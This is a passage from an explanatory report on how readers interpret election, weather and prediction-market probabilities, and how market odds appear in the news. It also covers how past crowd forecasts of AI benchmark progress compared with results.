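where *m* is the expected share of the vote, *s* is the standard error and Φ(*z*) is the proportion of a bell curve to the left of a point *z* standard errors above its centre. Here *z* is 1 and the chance is 84%. The example comes from the statistician Andrew Gelman, in *so what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), who thinks that even someone with a perfect understanding of probability would have to wrestle with it.

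Journalists can see a conflict between a close race and a candidate's chance of winning when there is hardly any. In October 2024, the Star Tribune reported that Donald Trump and Kamala Harris were essentially tied in the battleground states, but that bettors, who gave Trump close to a 60% chance, were "telling a different story". A candidate with an expected vote share of 50.5%, which is nearly a tie, has a 60% chance of winning if the standard error is 2 points.

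In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how readers handle forecasts of vote share and of the chance of winning. They described an imaginary US Senate race to 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center survey panel. Candidate A, unlike candidate B, was well qualified and shared most of the reader's views. Each person saw a forecast of A's vote share, A's chance of winning, or both. The share ranged from 45% to 55%, and the matching chance from 13% to 87%. Everyone then estimated both figures and rated how certain they were about who would win.

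| What people saw | Their average estimate of A's vote share | Their average estimate of A's chance |
|---|---|---|
| A will get 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| A has an 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the 87% chance of winning expected a landslide, while those who saw the 55% vote share thought the race was close to even. Some confused the two measures. Of those who saw only the chance, 8.6% gave a vote share within a point of it, compared with 0.6% of those who saw only the share. Overall, 38% gave the same number for both, although this includes the 17% who answered 50 twice, which was reasonable when the race was close.

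The paper's best-known claim is that probabilities make people more certain of the outcome. Readers who saw the chance of winning rated themselves about 7 points more certain, on a 100-point scale, than those who saw the vote share. But readers who saw a 55% vote share estimated the chance of winning at only 60%, when it was 87%, so the extra certainty brought people closer to the truth. The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the experiment had found people underconfident. Gelman saw no evidence of this, but the table supports Silver, since people who had just read "87%" put the chance at 70%. They did overestimate the size of the win.

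A chance of winning doesn't tell readers the vote share unless they also know how far the polls might be wrong. But to get from an 87% chance to a 64.6% share, a reader would have to assume a standard error of 13 points, which would make the polls almost useless.

Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018), in *High Chances and Close Margins*, dealt with this objection more fully. They told people about a jar of 99 red and green marbles, with the number of red ones chosen at random, and a statistician who had drawn 20 marbles, putting each one back. If 12 were red, the statistician would expect the jar to hold 18 more red marbles than green, and would put the chance of a red majority at 81%. Participants had enough information to work out either figure from the other, and they earned more for accuracy. They still overestimated the margin when shown the chance and underestimated the chance when shown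 the margin.

Urminsky and colleagues found the same pattern in real election forecasts and basketball games, and the forecast's format also affected bets. When one basketball team had a 91% chance of winning, people who saw that figure bet $2.39 more on the favourite than on its opponent, out of a $5 stake. People who saw the equivalent forecast of a 14-point win bet only $1.62 more. For a nearly even game, the format made no detectable difference.

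### Thirty per cent of what?

*A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues, 2005) asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast means. The survey offered three answers: it will rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the last, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten.

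About two-thirds of New Yorkers chose the meteorologists' meaning. Only a fifth to a third of people in the European cities did, and most preferred "30% of the time". The Europeans also tended to rate the correct answer as the worst of the three options, and one person in Milan called a percentage of days "most absurd".

Gigerenzer and colleagues argue that people misread probabilities when no one states the reference class, the set of cases a percentage refers to. They describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that the antidepressant Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. The psychiatrist meant that three to five in every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters.

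Several people in New York and Berlin thought that a 30% chance of rain meant three out of ten meteorologists expected rain. Readers would make the same mistake if they took LEAP's 23% to be the share of experts who expect the outcome.

The rain study probably overstates the confusion. When people explained the forecast in their own words, many restated it correctly, for example as "a 3 in 10 chance". In a 1980 survey in Oregon, which offered longer and clearer answers, only 3% of people chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading. The mistake also made little difference to what people said they would do. On average, those who understood the forecast would take an umbrella at a 56% chance of rain, compared with 54% for those who thought it referred to time and 51% for those who thought it referred to area.

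Exposure to probability forecasts didn't help people understand them much. Dutch forecasters had published chances of rain since 1975, but the Dutch public understood them little better than Athenians did, whose media didn't report them. The Dutch weather service may have added to the confusion by explaining that a 30–70% chance meant rain "in some places".

Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend explaining briefly in the forecast that a 30% chance of rain means at least a trace of rain follows three out of ten such forecasts, and that the percentage doesn't describe how long, where or how much it will rain. This is sensible and easy to do, but they didn't test whether it works.

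### When "likely" becomes "certain"

In the experiments, the average reader moved an 87% chance down to 70%, which gives little support to the common complaint that readers round a likely event up to a certain one. A minority may still round up, however, and people may do so later, when they remember a forecast or judge whether it was right. Westwood and colleagues suggest that such rounding partly explains why so many people said forecasters had got the 2016 US election wrong.

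Likely voters may have the same habit. More than a third of those surveyed said they would have less confidence in an election if the result differed from the market odds, according to Democracy Docket's *Election officials warn of the casino-ification of voting* (2026).

Rounding a probability to a yes or no is clearest among the people who pass forecasts on. An Italian meteorologist told Gigerenzer and colleagues that journalists there convert percentages into "it will rain or it will not rain". The Decoder did the same with even odds in its headline about "human-like AI by 2026".

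This kind of rounding matters most near 50%. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) uses computer simulations to model readers who see only headlines and take whoever is above 50% as the winner. For them, a move from 49% to 51% would reverse the forecast, while a move from 70% to 90% would change nothing. The study assumes this behavior and did not observe it in real readers, but it would explain how a small trade could produce a big news story.

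### What different formats improve

Frequencies help because they specify the group of cases a probability refers to. "Three to five out of every ten patients" is much harder to misread than "a 30–50% chance". Westwood and colleagues likewise cite research suggesting that people understand "if the election were repeated 1,000 times, candidate A would win 850 times" better than "an 85% chance".

In *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty* (2026), journalists discussing German election polls preferred a range to an exact percentage, and one suggested printing the average first with the range in brackets. They also worried that ranges for several parties would clutter a chart. A range may not be enough to change how people read a forecast. Westwood and colleagues also showed a 2-point margin of error to half the people who saw a vote share, and it had no effect on their answers, even though,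 taken literally, that margin would have made a candidate on 55% almost certain to win.

The statisticians Bauer, Klima and colleagues (2021) propose in *Mundus vult decipi, ergo decipiatur* that news reports on polls give the probability of an event instead of each party's vote share. This seems to conflict with what Westwood and colleagues' results suggest, but German elections raise different questions, such as whether a small party will clear the 5% threshold for seats in parliament. A party polling at 5.5% with a standard error of 1 point has about a 69% chance, which few people could work out from the share.

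In Westwood and colleagues' experiment, showing people both a candidate's vote share and the chance of winning reduced the proportion who gave the same answer for the two from 40% to 34%. But people who saw both numbers estimated the chance less accurately than people who saw the chance alone, because the vote share pulled their answers towards 50%.

*Correcting Misperceptions at a Glance* (2025) cites experiments in which charts showing a whole distribution led to better inferences than bars with error lines. In a hypothetical election, short text summaries and quantile dotplots kept readers' trust highest over time. However, readers could trust a chart without understanding it, or understand it without trusting it.

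A quantile dotplot might show a forecast as 20 dots, each representing a 5% chance. The invented AI forecast with a modal year of 2030 and a median of 2056 would have three dots up to the end of 2030, one in 2031, two in 2032–2036, four in 2037–2056, six in the rest of the century and four in a box marked "never". Readers could count the dots that fall before they expect to retire without knowing what a median is. No known study has tested such a chart on AI forecasts.

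Words can convey what a distribution leaves out, such as how confident forecasters are in their own method. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) describes earlier work suggesting that a written note on confidence beside a probability chart can change people's decisions, and extends the idea to forecasts over time. Its participants had a median score of 2 out of 4 on a graph-reading test, so designers can't assume that people will understand a better chart without an explanation.

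### Market odds on a trading forum

No known experiment has shown market odds to some readers and another format to others. In the closest recent study, *Prediction market visualizations, betting, and uncertainty*, Sah, Markant and colleagues (2026) collected about 12,000 posts from a Reddit forum about Kalshi. They selected 360 posts that contained charts of market data, then analysed 66 excerpts from the posts and comments.

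About half of the excerpts (35) involved people trying to work out what a chart showed, including whether a figure was a probability, a price or a payout. One user called a screen misleading because it showed 42%, the price of the last trade, beside a dollar amount based on what the user would get by selling immediately. Another forum member explained why the percentages for all possible outcomes needn't add up to 100. Each may come from a trade at a different time, so if three rival companies' contracts last sold at 50, 35 and 20 cents, the percentages add up to 105.

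These counts can't show how common such confusion is, because the researchers concentrated on comments in which people struggled or raised doubts. But the commenters chose to join a forum about prediction markets, so they probably know more about how the odds work than people who see them in a news story.

### Beliefs change and turnout barely does

Misreading a forecast matters more if people act on it. Westwood and colleagues tested whether they do, using a voting game with 1,171 people. Players started with $15 and joined one of two teams. They won $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't, and they could pay $1 to vote for it. Before voting, they saw a forecast of their team's vote share and chance of winning, both of which were random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 when it was 40 points away. Differences in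 the vote share had no detectable effect.

Large field studies point to smaller effects or none. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment with more than 16,000 voters before the 2010 elections for US state governors. Some saw the closest recent poll in their state and others saw the least close one. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race was, but official records showed no effect on turnout. In 2014, the researchers mailed similar information to about 80,000 households and could rule out that a close poll raised turnout by more than 0.8 percentage points.

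Other studies that Free Systems' *When Predictions Become News* reviews fit this pattern. In Massachusetts, researchers told some voters that their district's last election had been a tie, which barely affected turnout in the rerun. Close polls before Swiss referendums seem to have raised turnout by a few points. (The newsletter's author discloses consulting income from an investor in Kalshi.)

The field studies don't directly contradict the game, because none of them showed voters a probability of winning. They tested polls and information about close races, and vote shares made no detectable difference in the game either. Whether a published probability keeps real voters at home is still unknown. In the survey about the imaginary Senate race, 93% of people said they would vote whatever forecast they had seen, which left little room to detect an effect. Even the direction of any effect is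 uncertain. Agranov, Goeree and colleagues found in *What Makes Voters Turn Out* that people in laboratory elections voted more when they expected their side to be ahead.

### What should carry over to AI

No known study has given lay readers a crowd forecast of AI progress and checked how they interpreted it. Researchers have asked the public for their own AI forecasts, as Fors Connolly and colleagues did in Sweden, and have tested how people react to hearing that advanced AI is near. Neither kind of study shows whether people can interpret someone else's probability.

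The confusion between a chance and a margin is the finding most likely to apply to AI forecasts. It appeared with elections, basketball and marbles, so it doesn't seem to depend on the subject. The Taiwanese article made this mistake about AI when it described a 60-cent price for Anthropic as a two-point lead. Forecasts of dates could be misread in a similar way. Suppose a forecast of AGI follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years, and its median moves from the end of 2032 to the end of 2030. The chance of AGI by the end of 2031 then rises from 42% to 58%. One headline could report a shift of two years, and another could report that AGI had gone from unlikely to likely. The experiments suggest that the second would seem the bigger change.

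Readers may also interpret AI forecasts as closer to 50% than they are, taking a 13% chance of AGI as more likely than the forecasters do, as people did with a candidate's 13% chance of winning. This is less certain, because participants in the Senate experiment wanted candidate A to win, while readers' hopes and fears about AI are more mixed.

The effects on turnout shouldn't carry over to AI forecasts at all. A voter may stay at home because one more vote seems unnecessary, but a translator who retrains because of AI benefits whatever other translators decide. The field studies do show, more generally, that people can change their beliefs without changing their behavior.

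The reference class for a probability depends on the kind of AI forecast. Polymarket settles a question about the best AI model every month, so an exchange could eventually report how often contracts priced at 70 cents in that series have paid out. There is no such series for AGI, and Sarma and colleagues point out that even experts have no track record of predicting it.

People may also think differently about a question that has no repeated trials. *Variants of uncertainty influence extremity of probability judgments* contrasts a bingo player waiting for a number with a juror unsure whether a defendant is guilty. The player can imagine the draw turning out differently on other occasions, while the juror has to judge how much confidence the evidence justifies. A forecast of AGI is closer to the juror's case, so "in 30 out of 100 similar worlds" is a strained way to explain a 30% chance,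 though it may still be clearer than the percentage alone.

Open-ended dates add a problem that rain and election forecasts don't have, because those forecasts are about a known day. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI will ever have experiences of its own, some participants had to name the year by which the chance would reach 10%, and they couldn't answer "never". The public's median answer was 2030 and its average was 2108. A reader given only one of these numbers couldn't tell how far it was from the other.

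The largest difference between weather forecasts and AGI forecasts is in how the event is defined. Even rain has something like resolution criteria, since about 0.2 millimetres counts, an amount many people wouldn't notice. But anyone who misunderstands the forecast can look out of the window the next day, and they will usually agree with the meteorologist about whether it rained. Someone reading an AGI forecast may disagree with the forecasters about what counts as AGI, and could still disagree after the question has resolved.

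## Market odds in the news and how far the public trusts them

In the studies of election and weather forecasts, researchers asked people to read a number and think about it. Outside a study, people may come across market odds in passing, on a news channel or next to a share price. Most of the evidence on how they react concerns elections or prediction markets in general. No known poll has measured public opinion of market odds on AI.

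### Odds on the ticker

In December 2025 CNN became the first major news network to partner with a prediction market, according to the gambling news site InGame. Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025) reported that CNN would get a live feed of Kalshi's prices for stories on politics, news, culture and weather, and would use no other prediction market's data. Kalshi said a ticker would show the odds on screen during segments that used them.

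Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, told Axios that CNN wasn't paying for the data. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs journalism and media ethics at a Santa Clara University centre, says in *The Media Needs to Dig Deeper Into the Value Claims* that Kalshi pays CNN, and he wants CNN to disclose this to viewers. Both accounts could be true, since Kalshi could give its data away and also pay to have it shown. But viewers can't tell from the ticker whether it is closer to journalism or to advertising.

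In January 2026, Polymarket and Dow Jones (2026) announced an exclusive deal to show Polymarket's data in the Wall Street Journal, Barron's, MarketWatch and Investor's Business Daily. PYMNTS's *Dow Jones Consumer Platforms to Feature Polymarket’s Prediction Market Data* quotes Almar Latour, the Journal's publisher, describing the data as insight into "collective beliefs about future events", and Shayne Coplan, Polymarket's founder, referring to "real-time market probabilities". Latour's description is more careful because it reminds readers that the numbers come from people who could be wrong.

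An early Wall Street Journal article with Polymarket charts covered bets on where the US would carry out its next airstrike. *Don't just put the chart on the screen* (2026), a newsletter post by someone who trades on Kalshi and may earn referral fees from it, examined what the article told readers. The journalists described the prices as traders' implied probabilities and noted that traders were arguing over definitions, but didn't say how much money was involved. People had traded only $135,696 on a US strike on Colombia in 2026, and the post estimates that a few thousand dollars could have moved the price for a while.

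News items on AI odds have similar gaps. The Taiwanese item on Polymarket's October market gave the closing date but not the rules. The Brazilian article on the year-end market gave the amount traded, but its headline misdescribed the bet.

### A market on what AI is changing

PYMNTS, a news and research company that specialises in payments, has also set up its own prediction market. At the end of August 2026, its chief executive, Karen Webster, announced a partnership with the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com in PYMNTS's *AI Disruption Has Plenty of Opinions. Now It Has a Prediction Market*. The partners planned to open trading in September on contracts about how people and companies use AI.

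The announcement gave subject areas and promised the exact questions before trading opened. PYMNTS's own research settles all the contracts. PYMNTS describes three sources of data:

| Source | How often | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of 4,000 US adults | Monthly | Use of AI for health, education, work, shopping and everyday life |
| Survey of 500 US companies | Quarterly | AI agents in use, automation, productivity, and software that AI has replaced |
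| Company filings and earnings reports | Quarterly | AI investment and revenue, and effects on the workforce |

Webster promised more than 20 contracts at launch and about 25 more each quarter, but the market's own page, PYMNTS's *The AI Prediction Market*, lists more than 50 at launch and 50 more each quarter.

Each contract needs a defined group of people, a threshold and a date. An invented example is "At least 30% of US adults will say they used AI for a health question in October". Such a contract is much easier to settle than a question about AGI, and probably more useful to someone deciding whether to train as a pharmacist. But the traders would be forecasting what one company's survey will report, which is a little different from what Americans do. Webster acknowledges this, saying the prices will show "what our surveys will find".

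The difference matters most when the true figure is close to the threshold. Suppose 30.5% of adults really did use AI for a health question. If the survey works like a simple random sample of *n* people, the chance that it reports at least 30% is

$$P(\text{Yes}) = \Phi\left(\frac{30.5-30}{s}\right), \qquad s = 100\sqrt{\frac{0.305 \times 0.695}{n}}$$

where *s* is the standard error in percentage points and Φ is again the share of a bell curve below a given point. With 4,000 people the chance is about 75%. With 500, the size of the company survey, it is about 60%. Even a trader who knew the true share exactly should pay no more than 75 cents for the contract in the first case or 60 in the second.

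Webster gives the example of a contract rising from 30 to 70 cents over six weeks and says this would show that something had changed. That is probably right, but the change could be small. If traders expect their forecast of the survey result to be off by about 2 points, an increase in the share they expect from 29% to 31% would raise the price that much. People who confuse a chance with a margin, as many did in the election experiments, could easily conclude that AI use had more than doubled.

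PYMNTS calls its measurements independent, and Webster is right that no trader can change what 4,000 Americans did last month. But PYMNTS also writes the survey questions, profits from the partnership if the market does well, and plans to publish news about the contracts. Its staff could also know a survey's result before traders do and be tempted to trade on it, as AI companies' employees are before a launch.

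### Who looks at the odds

Three polls from early 2026 asked Americans about prediction markets. Ipsos ran one for the American Institute for Boys and Men (AIBM), which FiftyPlusOne's *How Americans feel about prediction markets* (2026) reports. Echelon Insights ran another for Paradigm (2026), an investment firm with a financial interest in the industry. Talker Research ran the third for Scripps News, which published it as *Most Americans doubt prediction markets can stop insider trading*.

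| | AIBM | Paradigm | Scripps News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 27 February – 1 March | 13–18 February | 14–22 April |
| Who answered | Americans, with extra people under 35 | 1,008 likely voters | 2,000 registered voters |
| Very or somewhat familiar with the markets | 21% | 40% | 43% at most |
| Have bet | 3% on Kalshi and 1% on Polymarket in the past six months | 17% | 19% |
| Opinion | 61% say closer to gambling, 8% closer to investing, 18% a mix | 32% favourable, 20% unfavourable, 48% no opinion | 65% say "no different from gambling operations" |

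Paradigm found that over a third of voters "use" prediction markets, but more than half of those users have never bet on one. Of all respondents, 19% only browse the odds for information, 11% only bet, and 6% do both. So a quarter of voters look up the odds for information, compared with 17% who bet.

These figures are probably too high. Only 39% of the same respondents said they had heard, seen or read anything about prediction markets in the past year, which is hard to reconcile with 36% using them. Paradigm and Scripps News both relied on people who volunteer for online surveys, and such samples can overstate uncommon behaviour. The AIBM poll found much less betting, though it asked only about the past six months and its figures are for particular sites. It found that 8% of men aged 25–34 had used Kalshi in that time, while Paradigm found that 38% of all voters aged 18–34 had bet on a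 prediction market.

The evidence that people see the markets as gambling is stronger. Scripps News asked whether people agreed with a blunt statement, a type of question that tends to attract agreement, but the AIBM poll got almost the same result when it let people choose between gambling, investing and a mix.

People can think of something as gambling and still find it informative. Bookmakers' odds on a football match, for example, are a good guide to who will win. Scripps News therefore asked separately about accuracy, and 56% said they did not trust the markets to predict events correctly. Among Generation Z, 67% believed the markets could predict accurately, compared with 44% of everyone surveyed.

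### Distrusting the exchange and believing the number

The survey in which over a third of likely voters said they would lose confidence in an election that went against the odds came from the Partnership for Large Election Jurisdictions, a network of election officials. Democracy Docket reported the survey in 2026 without giving its sample size or dates, and the election was hypothetical, so the exact share is uncertain. Still, it seems odd that so many would doubt an election because of the markets when, in the Scripps News poll, most people didn't trust them to predict events.

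They may be different people, and neither survey shows that anyone holds both views. In the Scripps News poll, 44% trusted the markets' predictions, which is more than enough to account for a third of voters.

A person could consider a prediction market unfair and still trust its odds without contradiction. In the Scripps News poll, 73% of respondents were concerned that people with inside knowledge could manipulate the markets and profit. Someone who thinks insiders set the price has a good reason to consider the exchange unfair, but also a reason to think the price is right.

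People can also forget, or never learn, where a number came from. Before Berlin's state election in 1999, the newspaper Tagesspiegel published daily prices from a market on each party's share of the vote. The Free Democrats stood at 4.23%, below the 5% a party needs to win seats. The party's local headquarters emailed members asking them to push up its price by buying contracts. According to an English translation in Free Systems, the email said many citizens saw the market not "as a game, but as a result of opinion polls".

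The email shows only what party officials believed about voters. But voters could easily have mistaken the market's prices for poll results, because the prices were expected vote shares and appeared in a newspaper that people trusted for other reasons. Even a voter with a low opinion of political betting might not have realised that the 4.23% came from bets. Party members had a reason to act on the email, but trading in the other parties' contracts also rose after it went out, so the extra activity can't all be attributed to members.

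People who don't particularly trust market odds can also use them to cast doubt on an election result. In June 2026, the final count in the Los Angeles mayoral primary didn't match the odds, and paid influencers spread rumours that this proved the election was rigged. Dean Logan, who runs elections in Los Angeles County, described a "whole new layer of misinformation and speculation".

Election results will sometimes go against the market odds, even when the odds are accurate and the elections are honest. The 2026 midterms covered 470 seats in Congress. If the favourite in every race had a perfectly calibrated 95% chance of winning, 23 or 24 favourites would be expected to lose. Anyone looking for suspicious results could point to those losses.

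### The price of moving a price

Andrew Hall, a political scientist who writes Free Systems, compared how hard it would be to manipulate two markets on Kalshi in December 2025. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of how many contracts people are offering to buy or sell at each price. To raise the price, a manipulator has to buy all the contracts on sale at lower prices.

In the market on whether JD Vance would win the 2028 presidential election, moving the last traded price from 30 cents to 33 would have cost a little over $30,000, and Hall expected other traders to push it back immediately. The market on Ohio's 2028 Senate race had far fewer contracts on sale and a much wider gap between buyers' offers and sellers' asking prices, so a large price move would have been cheap.

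Suppose a contract in such a market last sold for 32 cents. There are 200 on sale at 35 cents, 300 at 40, and more at 50. Someone who buys the first 500 and then one at 50 cents spends $190.50 and raises the last traded price to 50 cents. A news ticker that uses that price would show an 18-point jump.

The manipulator could recover most of that money by reselling the 501 contracts they now own. At 32 cents each, the contracts would bring in about $160, so the jump on the ticker would have cost $30 before fees. Even in the Vance market, someone who could resell at 30 cents would lose less than $3,000 of the $30,000. The main protections in a thick market are therefore the large sum needed up front and the traders who quickly reverse the move.

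Some historical evidence suggests that prediction markets recover quickly from attempts to manipulate their prices. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) describes a trader who sold heavily on the exchange TradeSports in October 2004. The price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 points in three minutes, but returned to its earlier level in less than an hour. In 2000, Rhode and Strumpf had placed random bets totaling about 2% of all trading in another presidential market. Prices there typically recovered within a few hours.

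The 2004 trader may still have got what they wanted. The attack used about $20,000, and Rhode and Strumpf estimate that the trader would have lost just over a tenth of that by buying the contracts back immediately. It received wide press coverage, including in the Wall Street Journal, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. But some of that coverage reported that a single investor had caused the fall, which was not good publicity for Bush's opponent.

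Smaller markets recover more slowly from manipulation. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, made trades that moved prices at random in 817 markets. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Prices were harder to manipulate in markets with more traders, more trading, and an outside source of probabilities. A market on when AI will pass some test may lack all three, whereas presidential markets have many traders, heavy trading, and polls and election models to check the price against.

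Small markets are common even on a subject as popular as the midterms. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms* (2026) analysed 7,466 markets on House and Senate races, with data up to 10 August. The top 1% of accounts on Polymarket made 68% of the trades by value, and ten accounts made 17%. Four-fifths of the Polymarket markets had fewer than 100 accounts taking part. The non-profit considers 87% of all the markets easy to manipulate because they had less than $10,000 in bets or very few traders.

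Some of these markets probably grew before November, since in 2024 people placed only 8% of their bets by this point in the campaign. The title also overstates the findings. Those ten accounts had bet on 426 of the 470 seats, which looks more like professional trading than an attempt to help a candidate, and an account that trades heavily doesn't necessarily set the price. A few well-informed traders could also forecast better than thousands of casual ones, but a reader can't tell from a price whether the few people behind it are well informed.

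### What journalists could add

G. Elliott Morris, who led the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight before it closed, thinks journalists should not report market odds. "Absolutely no one has to be reporting this information," Morris said in *A Bet Is Not a Poll* (2026), a CJR article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. Morris objects most to journalists uncritically treating the prices as the true probabilities. Nathaniel Rakich, a former FiveThirtyEight editor, adds that the odds reflect the conventional wisdom of people who bet on elections, who aren't a representative sample.

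This is a good reason not to present odds as public opinion, but a weaker reason to ignore them as forecasts, because forecasters can be right about voters without resembling them. Morris also has a stake in the argument as the owner of a polling site and a co-founder of FiftyPlusOne, which plans to publish its own election probabilities, though less prominently than other forecasters do.

A stronger objection, made in the Tow Center article, is that reporters can examine a pollster's methods, funding and past errors but can't find out why a price is what it is. Reporters can still investigate who is trading. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported suspicions that large bets on Donald Trump were an influence campaign. The bettor turned out to be a French investor who had paid for private polls and, as far as Hall can tell, simply wanted to make money.

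Dustin Gouker, who writes a newsletter on gambling, supports using prediction markets in journalism, with caveats. CJR reports that Gouker thinks they could renew interest in reporting and add live information to traditional forecasts. Hall makes a similar case, arguing that markets will become more useful as fewer people answer polls and AI-generated responses become harder to detect. Hall discloses consulting income from Meta and from a16z crypto, a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi. This is a reason to read Hall's defence with some care, though many of Hall's proposals would restrict what Kalshi's media partners could show.

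Hall wants broadcasters to ignore markets with too little money on offer, compare prices with polls, and look for manipulation when the two diverge. Hall also thinks exchanges should give television an average price, weighted by time or by the amount traded, instead of the price of the last trade.

An average weighted by time would withstand a sudden attack better than one weighted by the amount traded. If the Bush contract had stood at 54 for 23 hours and at 10 for one hour, the day's average would have been about 52, and viewers would have seen a fall of about 2 points instead of 44. Weighting by the amount traded could give manipulators more influence, because they trade heavily. Rhode and Strumpf found that trading during the 2004 attacks was about a hundred times the normal rate. Either average would also respond more slowly to real news, which is a drawback for exchanges that advertise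 live odds.

*Don't just put the chart on the screen* has a more detailed checklist, which asks journalists to report the total traded, excluding fake trades that people make with themselves, and the amount available to trade within 5 cents of the current price. It also asks them to mention unusual terms and past disputes over how similar contracts were settled, compare exchanges, and link to the contract.

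When CNN's data analyst Harry Enten cited Kalshi for a 14% "chance" that Republicans would hold the House, Vincent objected to the wording because the figure is traders' belief weighted by their wealth. That is technically right, but Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that prices are usually close to traders' average belief. The word "chance" therefore does little harm if the journalist says whose estimate it is, as in "Kalshi traders put the chance at 14%."

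For AI, the unusual terms are the most important item on any of these lists. Hall's minimum would have ruled out Polymarket's year-end market on the best AI model when it had only 89 traders, but not the much larger February 2026 market. Even if a journalist had reported the February market's price with the amount traded, the date and a link, readers would have misunderstood the bet unless the journalist also mentioned the leaderboard.

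## How crowd forecasts of AI have turned out

To judge how far to trust a forecast, journalists and their readers need to know how earlier forecasts turned out, as well as what the forecast means. The record for AI forecasts is short and mostly about test scores. Forecasters have usually underestimated progress, though by much less in 2025 than in 2022.

### The 2022 tournament

The 169 superforecasters and experts in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament worked in teams from June to October 2022 and went through four stages of forecasting and debate, according to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

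By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four results that AI later achieved. Three were scores on standard tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (the 57-subject exam in Barnett's Metaculus question) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). The fourth, which AI systems achieved in July 2025, was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

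| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad forecast is the hardest to excuse. Someone who had forecast 50% would have given the result 22 times the probability that the superforecasters did, and almost six times the probability that the experts did.

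Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and many would surely have given higher numbers by Christmas. But anyone who relies on a forecast for 2050 faces the same problem, because the forecasters haven't seen the next surprising development.

The forecasters overestimated progress in some technologies outside AI. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The forecasters also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

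Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public. The median of many forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant, which is good evidence for using a crowd. But the median was no more accurate than a simple rule that continued each existing trend.

Individual participants also failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Assuming no change works well for forecasting nuclear war over three years but very badly for forecasting AI test scores, so overall accuracy is a weak guide to accuracy on AI. The near-tie between superforecasters and experts also hides a difference on the AI questions, where experts assigned two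 and a half times as much probability to what happened as superforecasters did.

### A better year for forecasting test scores

By the end of 2024, forecasters had seen two years of rapid progress. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, then ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results in an article written with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

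AI Digest recruited most of the participants through its newsletter and its posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of any wider group. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

The survey asked for predictions of the best AI score on each of five tests. The starting scores here include scores from OpenAI's o3 model, announced in December 2024, for the tests where they were available.

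| Test | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

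On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points, while a forecast of no progress would have missed by 30. The forecasts were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench, too high for SWE-Bench Verified, and clearly too low for Cybench and OSWorld. Epoch AI suspects that forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they thought companies would be reluctant to advertise a model good at hacking.

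The forecasts were less accurate outside the tests. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the real figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given respondents an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also underestimated growth, expecting revenue to double or triple in a year when it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling from $6.4 billion would have given only $19.2 billion.

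Forecasters in the survey also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. All three ratings rose. OpenAI dropped a fourth category, persuasion, so the question about it was never resolved.

On one question, forecasters expected the share of Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem to rise from about 0.4% to 2%. It rose only to about 0.6%. People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much everyone else thought about it.

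### Two solved problems and an open question

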